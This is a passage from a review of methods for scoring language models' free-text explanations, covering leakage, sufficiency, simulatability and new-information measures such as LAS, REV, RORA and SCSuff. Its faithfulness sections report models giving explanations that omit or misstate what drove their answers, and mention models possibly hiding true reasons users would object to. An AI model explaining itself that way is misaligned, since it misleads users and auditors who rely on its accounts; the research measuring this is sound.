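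These scores are not very stable. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything twice with different random seeds, the score of −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66. When they used RoBERTa-Large instead of T5-Base as the scorer, the score for human explanations on inference fell from 4.31 to −1.09. A difference of a few points between two systems could easily disappear with another scorer.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

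According to Hase and colleagues, T5 can predict the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. Rajani and colleagues, however, found the correct answer in only 58% of CoS-E explanations. Paraphrases and lucky guesses probably account for some of the gap, since a scorer with three options guesses correctly a third of the time. Wording can also give an answer away without naming it. A scorer trained on e-SNLI can learn that phrases like "You can not infer they are at church" go with the label "neutral".

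Good evidence can also look like leakage. If an explanation states that milk spoils quickly above 5 °C, a scorer may predict "refrigerator" without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues therefore do not treat leakage as a fault, and only want to keep leaking explanations from dominating the average. Crowdworkers rated leaking explanations slightly higher, and their ratings showed no clear relation to LAS.

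Grouping by leakage has two weaknesses. The smaller group counts for half the score, however few explanations it contains, and if it is empty, LAS requires a division by zero. Separating the groups also doesn't stop a leaking explanation from earning credit within its own group. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, encountered both problems when they scored restated answers as a control. They used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, and ECQA:

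| Explanation | Rationale Quality, StrategyQA | LAS, StrategyQA | Rationale Quality, ECQA | LAS, ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.138 | 0.024 | 0.425 | 0.365 |
| Question and answer joined into a statement | 0.376 | 0.131 | 0.402 | 0.425 |
| "The answer is ..." | 0.406 | undefined | 0.432 | 0.506 |

On both datasets, the sentence "The answer is ..." scores better than the human explanations on every measure for which it has a score. Adding this sentence to the human explanations on StrategyQA raised their Rationale Quality from 0.138 to 0.406. The sentence gets the same score by itself, presumably because the scorer uses only the stated answer.

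This control is easy to run, and any new measure should have to pass it. But it can't repair a measure that fails, and a measure that passes may still miss subtler leaks. RORA and an earlier measure, *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), are designed to discount restated answers as part of measuring new information.

Another remedy is to remove the answer before the scorer reads the explanation. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak replace option letters and copied option text with a mask symbol. This hides the answer in "The answer is B" but not in a paraphrase such as "the cold appliance in the kitchen". Masking can also remove evidence. "The refrigerator is at 4 °C and the cupboard is at 20 °C" becomes a sentence about two unnamed places, and the scorer can no longer tell which one is cold. An explanation that compares the options loses more than one that never mentions them, even if the comparison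 is the better argument.

A mask can itself be a clue to the words it hides. Jiang and colleagues give the example of English negation, which attaches to an auxiliary verb. If the verb after a mask has an unexpected form, the hidden words are probably something like "did not". The team's pilot experiments showed that models picked up such patterns, so RORA rewrites suspicious words instead of masking them.

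Even aggressive masking can leave clues to the answer in an explanation. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) describes an audit of 60 explanations of chess moves under four levels of masking. An automatic detector found clues in 56.7% of them at each of the first three levels and in none at the strictest. But the detector detects only certain kinds of clue, such as square names and mentions of promotion, and the strictest mask removes all of those. The paper acknowledges that a description of the strategy can still narrow down the move.

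For long reasoning, researchers can instead cut the text off before the answer appears. To locate the answer, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) searches for the number in competition mathematics and, in other tasks, asks a language model to find the first full statement of the answer. Both methods can err, because the number may appear in an intermediate step long before it is given as the answer, and a reader may be able to infer the answer before it is stated.

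Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models growing portions of the reasoning of 12 larger models and ranked the larger ones by how often the small ones then answered correctly. When they counted only the portions before the answer appeared, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, though the lowest was 0.61. Leakage of the answer therefore explains only part of the ranking, at least for long reasoning; a two-sentence explanation often has no useful portion before the answer.

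### Choosing a scorer and a target

An explanation can't improve a scorer's predictions if the scorer already has the information it contains. A scorer with too little background information may also give an explanation credit for things every reader knows. Hase and colleagues acted as scorers themselves for 600 data points. In 159 of these, the explanation had an effect of 1 on T5, but in 104 of the 159 it had an effect of 0 on the human scorer, often because the person could already predict the answer from the input. It is difficult to find a scorer with about the same knowledge as the intended reader, so it seems better to use several scorers and report each one's results separately.

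Rankings may stay similar when the scorer changes, even if individual scores don't. Roytburg and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion) as scorers, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. This is more reassuring than the result with RoBERTa-Large, but the study compared models whose reasoning differed greatly in length and style. Short explanations of similar quality would be harder to rank.

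Researchers must also choose whether to train the scorer or prompt it. A trained scorer learns the task and how explanations in the dataset usually look, including giveaways like "can not infer". It may also ignore part of what it is given. Hase and colleagues found that theirs relied too heavily on explanations and did badly without them, which would make the baseline too low and the gain too large. They fixed this by randomly leaving out either the input or the explanation during training. A prompted scorer avoids these problems and takes less work to set up, but its training data may include a public benchmark's questions and answers.

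The target can be the correct answer or the explainer's answer, which are the same if the explainer receives the correct answer in advance. When sufficiency means support for a given answer, the explainer's answer is the better target, because an explanation can support a wrong answer well. However, a scorer that has learned to imitate a particular model may predict that model's habits instead of weighing the evidence. *FRAME* (2022) associates language-model scorers with faithfulness for this reason, and human scorers with plausibility. Related tests, by Hong and Roth and in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), use the model's answers to follow-up questions as the target, so they measure something other than support.

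The scorer may or may not see the input. In an example from Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, the question asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the answer is "have fun". The explanation, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, makes sense only alongside the question. With human explanations from the second version of CoS-E, their scorer reached 68.63% without the input and 80.84% with it.

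They describe the explanation-only test as a test of sufficiency, whereas Hase and colleagues use it to detect leakage. The results match, at 97.67% and about 97% for e-SNLI, and 84.84% and about 85% for the first version of CoS-E. The same score can therefore be read as evidence for or against an explanation. Showing the scorer the input is the better way to test support, since people normally read an explanation after the question.

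Recent tests mostly use prompted scorers and the correct answer:

| Test | Scorer | Target | Baseline | Precaution against leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahedzadeh and Bahrak | prompted Qwen3 1.7B | correct answer | reported separately | masks option letters and copied options |
| Wang and Wei | prompted Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models | correct answer | reported separately | removes answer statements in a control |
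| Roytburg and colleagues | prompted Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B | correct answer | not subtracted | stops before the answer in a control |
| *RLPR* | the model in training | correct answer | subtracted | removes the final answer only |
| *GeneralThinker* | the model in training | correct answer | not subtracted | removes the final answer only |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | trained model of the same type as the explainer | explainer's answer | subtracted | uses only words from the input |

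Wang and Wei use the most extensive controls. Removing every sentence that declared an answer lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. They also replaced words copied from the correct option with words from a wrong one, and the scorer chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. Simple copying therefore can't explain most of the gain.

But the reasoning didn't have to be coherent to make Wang and Wei's scorers more accurate, either. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, one scorer's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 84.2% when it was given the reasoning. When Wang and Wei shuffled the words of the reasoning, accuracy was still 69.6%, so 57% of the gain remained. When they shuffled the words in blocks of three, it was 78.3%. Scoring a shuffled copy of each explanation would be an easy way to measure how much of its sufficiency score depends on what its sentences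 say.

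## Measuring whether an explanation accounts for the model's own output

A scorer can show that an explanation supports an answer, but the model that wrote it may have reached the answer another way. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. In the premise, an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

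The explanation gives a decent reason for the second answer, and a scorer would probably give it credit. But the man was also sweeping the ground in the first version, where the model answered "neutral". The two versions differed only in the word "greyish", which the explanation doesn't mention. Siegel and colleagues could discover this only by changing the input and rerunning the same model.

An explanation can accurately describe why a model gave an answer even if the reason is a poor one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb", and states this rule as its explanation.

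Running the model again shows its behaviour, not its internal computation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind therefore measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Their point also applies to the tests from 2025 and 2026. A mismatch between explanation and behaviour is evidence against the explanation, but a match doesn't establish that the model worked as described.

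### Other inputs that fit the explanation

If an explanation fully accounts for an output, the model should give the same output for any other input that the explanation fits. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses a definition by Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) that turns this idea into a score:

local sufficiency = Pr[f(z) = f(x)]

where f(x) is the model's output for the original input x, and z is a random input from among those that the explanation fits. A score of 1 means that the output is always the same.

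Suppose a model answers that Sam's milk belongs in the refrigerator and explains that milk should go wherever it stays below 5 °C. This explanation fits many kitchens. If the refrigerator works, the model answers "refrigerator". If the refrigerator has broken down and warmed to 12 °C but there is a cellar at 4 °C, the model answers "cellar". Local sufficiency is 1 if z always comes from kitchens with working refrigerators. If 40% of the refrigerators are broken, it falls to 0.6, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

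Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove a general version of this in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*. If a model's output is not constant given an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. To avoid this, an explanation must determine the output. "The refrigerator is at 4 °C and the cupboard is at room temperature" would do so if these are the only two places, but it contains no new information. Copying the entire input would work for almost any question.

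*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that an explanation that simplifies a model must be wrong for some inputs, and that a modest shift towards those inputs exposes the error even if the model stays the same. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless its publisher also states which inputs it covers.

For an extract there is an obvious choice: keep the selected words and vary the rest. Free text doesn't divide the input in this way. The solution of Nguyen and colleagues is to have the model itself write the other inputs:

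1. The model answers the original input.
2. It explains its answer.
3. Given the explanation, it writes alternative inputs.
4. It answers each alternative input with the same task prompt as before.

The SCSuff score then uses information theory to measure how much the new outputs differ from the original one. If the two output distributions match, the explanation has what the paper calls self-consistent sufficiency. In the milk example, the model might originally answer "refrigerator" every time, but describe ten kitchens, four of which have a broken refrigerator. The score would then compare 100% "refrigerator" with a mixture of 60% "refrigerator" and 40% "cellar".

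With this method, researchers don't have to guess in advance which influences on the answer the explanation might omit. In an older type of test, they add a hint such as "Suggested answer is (A)" to a question, then check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. This can only detect failures that involve the hint. Another type of test compares scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, but it doesn't directly assess the explanation's content.

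Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, even though they consider the setting favourable to the model, presumably because the model chooses the inputs and only has to be consistent with itself. SCSuff scores agreed with the results of tests that target particular features, where those tests were applicable. The scores correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy and output entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across outputs. An earlier version of the paper, *Sufficiency is Relative*, calls SCSuff "uncorrelated" with these properties. Either way, there is little reason to expect that larger models alone will solve the problem.

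The model's internal activity at the final token also predicted which explanations would get the highest and lowest scores. This might eventually help flag bad explanations without generating more inputs and having the model answer them.

A low score does not always mean that the explanation is at fault. A model that is bad at step 3 may write inputs that don't fit its explanation, and these can easily produce different outputs. If it writes near-copies of the original input, the score will be too high. The standard is also strict. The rule about 5 °C fails because it doesn't include the temperatures in Sam's kitchen, even though it describes exactly what the model does in every kitchen.

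### Changing or keeping the cited factors

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ask models to choose the three most influential factors from a fixed list. The researchers then edit those factors in the input. This avoids the problem of finding inputs that fit an explanation.

In the first task, a model recommends one of 13 financial advisers to a client whose profile has 18 fields, such as age, goals and investible assets. In the second, a model rates the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to get around a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) or a request for illegal advice. Each task has 100 synthetic inputs. Four of the study's eight models are the same model, GPT-5.4, with different amounts of reasoning. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini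 3.5 Flash.

Each factor gets two scores, each based on three trials:

necessity = share of trials in which changing only this factor changes the output

sufficiency = share of trials in which keeping this factor and removing the others preserves the output

The necessity test replaces a client field with a very different valid value, or deletes a risky passage. The sufficiency test replaces the other 17 client fields with "[UNKNOWN]", or deletes the other risky passages. Both tests keep the list of advisers and the ordinary request.

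| Averages across the eight models | Adviser task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Models' explanations partly reflect what affects their decisions, but they often leave out a factor that matters more than one they cite. In the risk task, the explanations cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice scored higher on both measures. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out fewer factors with high sufficiency. In the adviser task, the share of responses with such an omission fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. Its ranking of the cited factors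 did not improve as steadily.

The figures for the adviser task probably look worse than they should. They compare the best of 15 uncited factors with the worst of three cited ones, so an uncited factor has many chances to score higher, sometimes by luck. When Pawar and colleagues compared the three cited factors with the three highest-scoring uncited ones, average necessity was 0.584 for the cited factors and 0.561 for the uncited ones. The cited factors were about as good as the best uncited ones, which is far better than a random choice would be.

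The necessity scores also partly reflect sensitivity to wording. In a check on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers replaced a risky passage with another expressing the same type of risk. The rating still changed about 31% of the time, whether the model had ranked that risk first, second or third. Replacing the first-ranked risk with a contrasting one changed the rating 71% of the time. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to such tests because removing a comma can change a model's output. Reporting the effect of a harmless edit next to each necessity score would partly answer this objection.

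The sufficiency scores have a different weakness in that they assess one factor at a time. In the adviser task, a cited factor alone preserved the recommendation only 26% of the time. This isn't surprising when 17 of the 18 fields read "[UNKNOWN]", and we can't infer much from it about whether the three cited factors are sufficient together, which is how a reader would understand the explanation. Keeping all three and removing the other 15 would be a better test.

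It is also unclear how far the results apply to free text. Pawar and colleagues had models pick factors from a fixed list because the models named their factors differently each time. When they repeated a question from the adviser task, 93% of the top-three positions changed if the model could use its own words, and 24% changed if it had to use the list. Much of this difference may come from paraphrasing, but a test that edits the cited factors requires knowing which part of the input each phrase refers to.

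### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They measure whether an explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer a similar question.

One of the datasets describes heart patients. The first model takes a patient's description, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The predictor receives the description, the answer and a second patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. It predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Both patients come from the real dataset, which avoids the odd inputs that random edits can produce.

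Mayne and colleagues call their score normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means the predictor is always right when given the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations make it less accurate.

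The evaluation covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, with results averaged over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5% and accuracy gains from 3.8 to 10.8 points. NSG varied more across datasets, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some error is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but for Qwen3-32B this inconsistency still allowed a maximum NSG of 77.8%, well above its score of 35.6%.

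Some explanations misled the predictors. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading about 5–15% of the explanations. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. It chose the men's deaths both times, and a reader applying its stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice in the second case.

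Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one by a model that knows nothing about how the first model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
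| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped the predictor more than another model's did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences are statistically clear but small. Another model's explanation provided about 88–95% of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from general reasoning about the question, which different models may share. The result supports using explanations to predict behaviour, but it is only weak evidence that models can observe how they decide.

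### How both results can hold

An explanation can be insufficient and still help with prediction. Suppose a predictor knows that a model chose the refrigerator for Sam's milk, and has to guess the model's answer for a kitchen with a broken refrigerator and a cold cellar. Without the explanation, the predictor might guess "refrigerator" again. With the rule about 5 °C, it can check the temperatures and correctly predict "cellar". The rule still fails the test of self-consistent sufficiency, because it fits both kitchens but the outputs differ. A sufficient explanation has to determine the output by itself, and this rule does so only in combination with the details of the kitchen.

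NSG and SCSuff also set different standards. NSG gives credit for any improvement in prediction, and even the best explanations in the study left nearly two thirds of the predictors' errors uncorrected. Sufficiency requires that nothing outside the explanation affects the output. A model that cites two of the five factors that influenced its output could score well on NSG and poorly on SCSuff.

The inputs also differ, because Mayne and colleagues changed at most two features of a real case, whereas a model that writes its own alternatives can vary anything the explanation leaves open. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues implies that results from such different sets of inputs may not agree, even if the score were the same.

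Which result matters more depends on how the explanation is used. It can help a doctor somewhat in predicting how the model would judge a slightly older patient, but an auditor can't rely on it to rule out a hidden influence, such as the patient's sex. Explanations can score well on average for prediction and still omit that influence.

### Explanations that mention everything

A model can defeat some tests for omissions by mentioning everything. Siegel and colleagues studied this problem with 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, such as "greyish", into examples from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, a dataset where the task is to identify which of two sentences violates common sense. They recorded whether the insertion changed the model's answer and whether its new explanation mentioned the inserted word. After filtering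 out the most unnatural sentences, they had 20,000 insertions per dataset.

An older measure, the Counterfactual Test, measures how often a model's explanations mention the words that changed its answer. A model that copies the whole input into every explanation scores 100%, even though its explanations don't show which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues instead use the phi-CCT, which is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer (yes or no) and whether the explanation mentioned it (yes or no). Explanations score above zero on average only if they mention influential words more often than other words, so copying words indiscriminately no longer raises the score. The phi-CCT can be computed from the model's text alone, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in an earlier correlation that also requires the model's probabilities.

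But the correlation also depends on how often insertions change the answer, which has nothing to do with the explanations. Suppose a model writes brief explanations when asked to be concise and longer ones when asked to be comprehensive, with these results:

| | Brief | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions words that changed the answer | 40% | 80% |
| Mentions words that did not | 10% | 40% |
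| phi-CCT if half of insertions change the answer | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| phi-CCT if 1.4% do | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The comprehensive explanations score higher when influential words are common. When influential words are rare, the brief ones score higher, because nearly every inserted word is unimportant and mentioning unimportant words lowers the score more than missing important ones. Siegel and colleagues found the figure of 1.4% for Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE. Because random insertions rarely change an answer, the correlation favoured concise explanations from this model. That shouldn't count as evidence that concise explanations are more faithful.

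Their second measure, F-AUROC, doesn't require choosing between brief and comprehensive explanations. They prompt the model for five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and the middle level has no instruction about length. For each level, they plot the share of influential words that the explanations mention against the share of uninfluential ones. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5, for explanations that don't distinguish influential words from uninfluential ones, to 1, for explanations that distinguish them perfectly. The two columns in the table above would together give 0.74, however rare the influential words are. A model scores well if its brief explanations pick out influential words and its longer ones add a larger share of the influential words than of the uninfluential ones.

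All of these measures count mentions, which is a crude way to assess an explanation. If Qwen2.5-72B had written that the building's greyish colour was irrelevant, it would have received credit for mentioning "greyish", even though the statement would have been false.

Within each family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on every measure. Other studies only partly support this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the input to change that decision, and larger models' edits succeeded more often. Mayne and colleagues found a steady rise with size in Qwen 3 and an upward trend in Gemma 3, but no clear trend among proprietary models. They suggest that size stops mattering above a modest level of capability. The weak correlation between size and SCSuff could have a similar cause,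 or it could reflect the stricter standard, because a larger model may cite more of what influenced it and still omit enough for the output to vary.

Siegel and colleagues hope that faithfulness will keep improving as models do, but they limit this hope to ordinary commonsense tasks. In those tasks, the true reason for a correct answer usually also convinces people, so training a model to please its users gives it little incentive to hide that reason. The incentive changes when users would object to the true reason, and inserting random adjectives into commonsense questions can't measure how honest explanations are in such cases.

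## Measuring new information

An explanation is vacuous if it only joins the question to its answer. "The milk goes in the refrigerator" is a vacuous explanation for the question about Sam's milk, but it would still help a scorer predict "refrigerator". To measure new information, researchers have to discount whatever the question and answer already contain, and the simplest way is to compare words.

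### Counting new words

Li and colleagues report a score called Novelty:

Novelty = distinct words in the explanation that are absent from the input and answer / all distinct words in the explanation

The score needs no second model, but it depends only on which words appear. "Cows lay eggs every winter" is false and irrelevant to where milk should be kept, but it scores 100% as an explanation because none of its five words is in the question or answer. "Only the refrigerator is below 5 °C" scores 14%, since "only" is the single new word among seven (counting "5" and "°C" separately). This explanation is much more useful, because it compares each place with the limit on the carton, which the input leaves to the reader. Synonyms also raise the score. "Dairy belongs inside the fridge" scores 80%, though it only repeats the question and answer in other words.

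Li and colleagues' published averages allow a rough comparison of Novelty with people's ratings of new information. On ECQA, the Spearman correlation between the two across their six systems is −0.09. Raters ranked the system with the smallest share of new words, 46.87%, third. Counting pairs of adjacent words instead of single words raises the correlation to 0.66, probably because it catches some new combinations of old words. On e-SNLI, the correlations are 0.71 for single words and 0.77 for pairs. Six systems are too few to establish much, but the ECQA result is a good reason not to rely on single words.

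Overlap with the input can be a sign that an explanation is on topic as well as a sign of copying. In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) calculated the share of the input's distinct words that recur in the explanation. They found that this share correlates with their relevance score, which estimates how much information the explanation carries about the input.

### Usable information

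A better measure would credit a sentence only if it helped someone reach the answer. Mutual information does this, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Suppose someone translates every explanation into a fixed secret code. The mutual information with the answer stays the same, because a good enough codebreaker could recover every word. But a small language model would get nothing from the coded text.

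Usable information replaces the ideal reader with a chosen family of models, V, such as everything one can get by training T5 Large. The uncertainty that remains about the answer Y, given some text B, is

H_V(Y | B) = the lowest average of −log f[b](y) that any model f in V can reach

where f[b](y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after reading b. The conditional form, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what the explanation R adds for a model that already has B:

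I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

In theory, this average can't be negative, because the best model could ignore the explanation. It can be positive even when the explanation contains no new facts. For example, "Only the refrigerator is below 5 °C" follows from the input, so it would teach an ideal reader nothing, but it might greatly help a model that is bad at comparing temperatures. Unlike word counts, usable information therefore counts useful inferences as new, but what counts as new depends on the model.

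The measured amount of new information also depends on which baseline B is chosen. Zhu and Rudzicz use random noise, which contains no information about the answer, so "the milk goes in the refrigerator" counts as highly informative. B must contain the information in such sentences for the measure to discount them.

### REV

Chen and colleagues do this in REV by using a vacuous explanation as B. The procedure has four steps:

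1. A program joins the question and answer into a statement, b. "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."
2. One copy of T5 Large, g′, learns to predict the answer from b.
3. Another copy, g, learns to predict it from b together with a human-written explanation, r.
4. For each explanation to be scored, REV = log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y).

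For natural language inference, the program fills in a template such as "premise implies hypothesis" and then paraphrases the result so that the scorers can't learn the template.

Suppose g′ reads "The milk should go in the refrigerator" and gives the answer "refrigerator" a probability of 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, three explanations might score as follows:

| Explanation | Probability from g | REV |
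|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in fresh milk multiply quickly at room temperature and slowly at 4 °C. | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| The refrigerator is where the milk should go. | 0.25 | 0 |
| Everything in Sam's kitchen keeps best in the cupboard. | 0.05 | −2.32 |

A positive score means the explanation supports the answer with something beyond the restatement. Zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it points away from the answer. These are the intended meanings, but a trained scorer can get individual cases wrong.

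g′ is uncertain even when b contains the answer, because the scorers are given neither the original question nor the options. The statement about milk could equally come from the question "What should go in the refrigerator?", whose answer is "milk". The scorer has to infer which words are the answer, so an explanation can earn some credit just by indicating which words those are.

REV also cannot exceed the baseline scorer's loss, −log g′[b](y), because no probability exceeds 1 and so log g[r,b](y) is at most zero. In the example, this ceiling is 2 bits. If g′ had given "refrigerator" a probability of 0.95, the ceiling would be 0.07 bits, and even a perfect explanation would score close to zero.

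### What REV found

Chen and colleagues scored explanations written by humans and three kinds generated by T5 Large. One of their datasets was QuaRTz, which contains questions such as whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks. They used the general statements of knowledge in QuaRTz as explanations.

| Dataset | People | T5, given the correct answer | T5, answer first | T5, explanation first |
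|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

If the logarithms are natural, 0.794 means that ECQA's human-written explanations multiplied the answer's probability by a geometric average of about 2.2. For e-SNLI, the factor was only 1.08.

Chen and colleagues attribute e-SNLI's low scores to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B". That is probably part of the reason, but a low ceiling on the scores could be another. A vacuous explanation that says a running dog "indicates" a dog at the beach practically states the label "entailment", which leaves little for any explanation to add. We can't separate the two causes without the baseline scorer's average loss for each dataset. Human ratings conflict, so they don't settle the question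 either. Li and colleagues' raters gave human-written e-SNLI explanations 2.97 out of 3 for new information, slightly more than ECQA's 2.88, but raters in Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues' study clearly favoured ECQA.

Comparing sources within one dataset is safer. Chen and colleagues checked such a comparison with a human study on 230 ECQA questions. Three online workers judged each explanation from the four sources, first deciding whether it justified the answer. If they decided it did, they rated how much information it added, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough). Explanations that the majority rejected got −1. The workers' ratings ranked the four sources in the same order as REV, while Rationale Quality and LAS swapped the last two.

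This is fairly weak support for REV. It concerns the order of four averages, and REV's averages for the two sources in dispute are only 0.024 apart. The study also left out vacuous explanations, because the workers' training had already taught them to spot these, so it didn't test REV's main claimed advantage against people's independent judgement. The automatic comparison did include them, and REV scored them low, while the two older measures scored them high.

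Chen and colleagues also applied REV to 250 commonsense explanations by GPT-3 that people had already rated. A positive REV score matched people's judgment of whether the explanation supported the answer in 80% of cases. But about 75% of the people's ratings for support were "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" might do nearly as well.

### What a high score can hide

REV doesn't check facts, and it takes the given answer as its target whether or not the answer is correct. The published examples, some of them paraphrased here, include several high scores that are hard to defend:

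| Question and answer | Explanation | REV |
|---|---|---|
| Where would you put a car near your house? *Driveway* | A driveway is a place near the house, and a car can go in it. | 0.48 |
| Where would you put a car near your house? *Driveway* | Driveways are located in cars. | 0.43 |
| What is likely to happen if you do housework all day? *Backache* (the dataset's answer is "get tired") | Backache is being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. | 1.33 |
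| What might you do plenty of when you watch a film with friends? *Have fun* | When you watch a film with friends, you might do plenty of fun. | 1.47 |
| Which public place is likely to have popcorn? *Movie theater* | Public places have popcorn. | −1.27 |

The explanation about the film is the most worrying because it is almost exactly the kind of restatement REV is supposed to discount. It probably scored well because repeating "fun" showed the scorer which words of the statement were the answer.

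The scores look better on average than in these individual cases. For 250 ECQA answers, Chen and colleagues took sentences from a knowledge base that mentioned the answer but had no particular connection to the question. These sentences averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human-written explanations of the same answers. The knowledge-base sentences include the one about driveways and "Bark is covering", which scored −4.37 as an explanation of how dogs communicate.

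Wrong answers are a more systematic problem for using REV as a sign of reliability. GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, wrote reasoning before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3's reasoning had an average REV score of 0.92 and LaMDA's had 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA only 59%. For both models, the scores for right and wrong answers were distributed similarly. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting REV next to accuracy.

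Finally, the scorers learn from human-written explanations, so poor explanations make the scores less reliable. A scorer trained on CoS-E, for example, might learn to ignore most explanations and then score a good one too low. The size of the model also affects the scores. Chen and colleagues found that four types of scorer ranked the sources of explanations in the same order but gave different scores. When Jiang and colleagues used the smaller T5-Base, ECQA's human-written explanations averaged 0.284, about a third of the original figure.

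### RORA

Jiang and colleagues mainly object that REV's vacuous explanation can reveal the answer. One StrategyQA question is about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Joining it to the answer "True" produces "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", and a scorer can learn to predict "True" from a positive statement and "False" from a denial. The baseline loss is then close to zero, and so is the highest possible score.

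They also object that people judge an explanation after reading the question, whereas REV's scorers read only a restatement. An explanation can therefore earn credit just for repeating the question. In one experiment, such an explanation got a REV score of 0.436, probably because the scorer could compare the question with the restatement and see which words had been filled in.

RORA gives both of its scorers the question and tries to remove the benefit of leaked answers in three steps:

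1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. A standard method (integrated gradients) estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction, and words with a high average contribution across the dataset count as leaks. The model is small on purpose: it can pick up "the answer is" but is unlikely to learn to reason from evidence.
2. T5-Base rewrites the leaking words once for each possible answer. On StrategyQA, this produces one dataset in which the clues point to "True" and another in which they point to "False". The correct answers stay the same, so the clues become useless. Most of the other words survive, because the model can predict them from the question.
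3. A scorer trains on all the rewritten datasets together. A penalty applies whenever scaling its predictions up or down would improve its results on one of these datasets, which discourages it from relying on clues that work in only some of them.

The final score compares this scorer, p₁, with another, p₀, that sees only the question x:

RORA = log p₁(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)

The test uses the original explanations, with their leaks intact. If the training has worked, adding "The answer is True" should make no difference. On StrategyQA it made very little:

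| Explanation | REV | RORA | RORA without the three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.121 |
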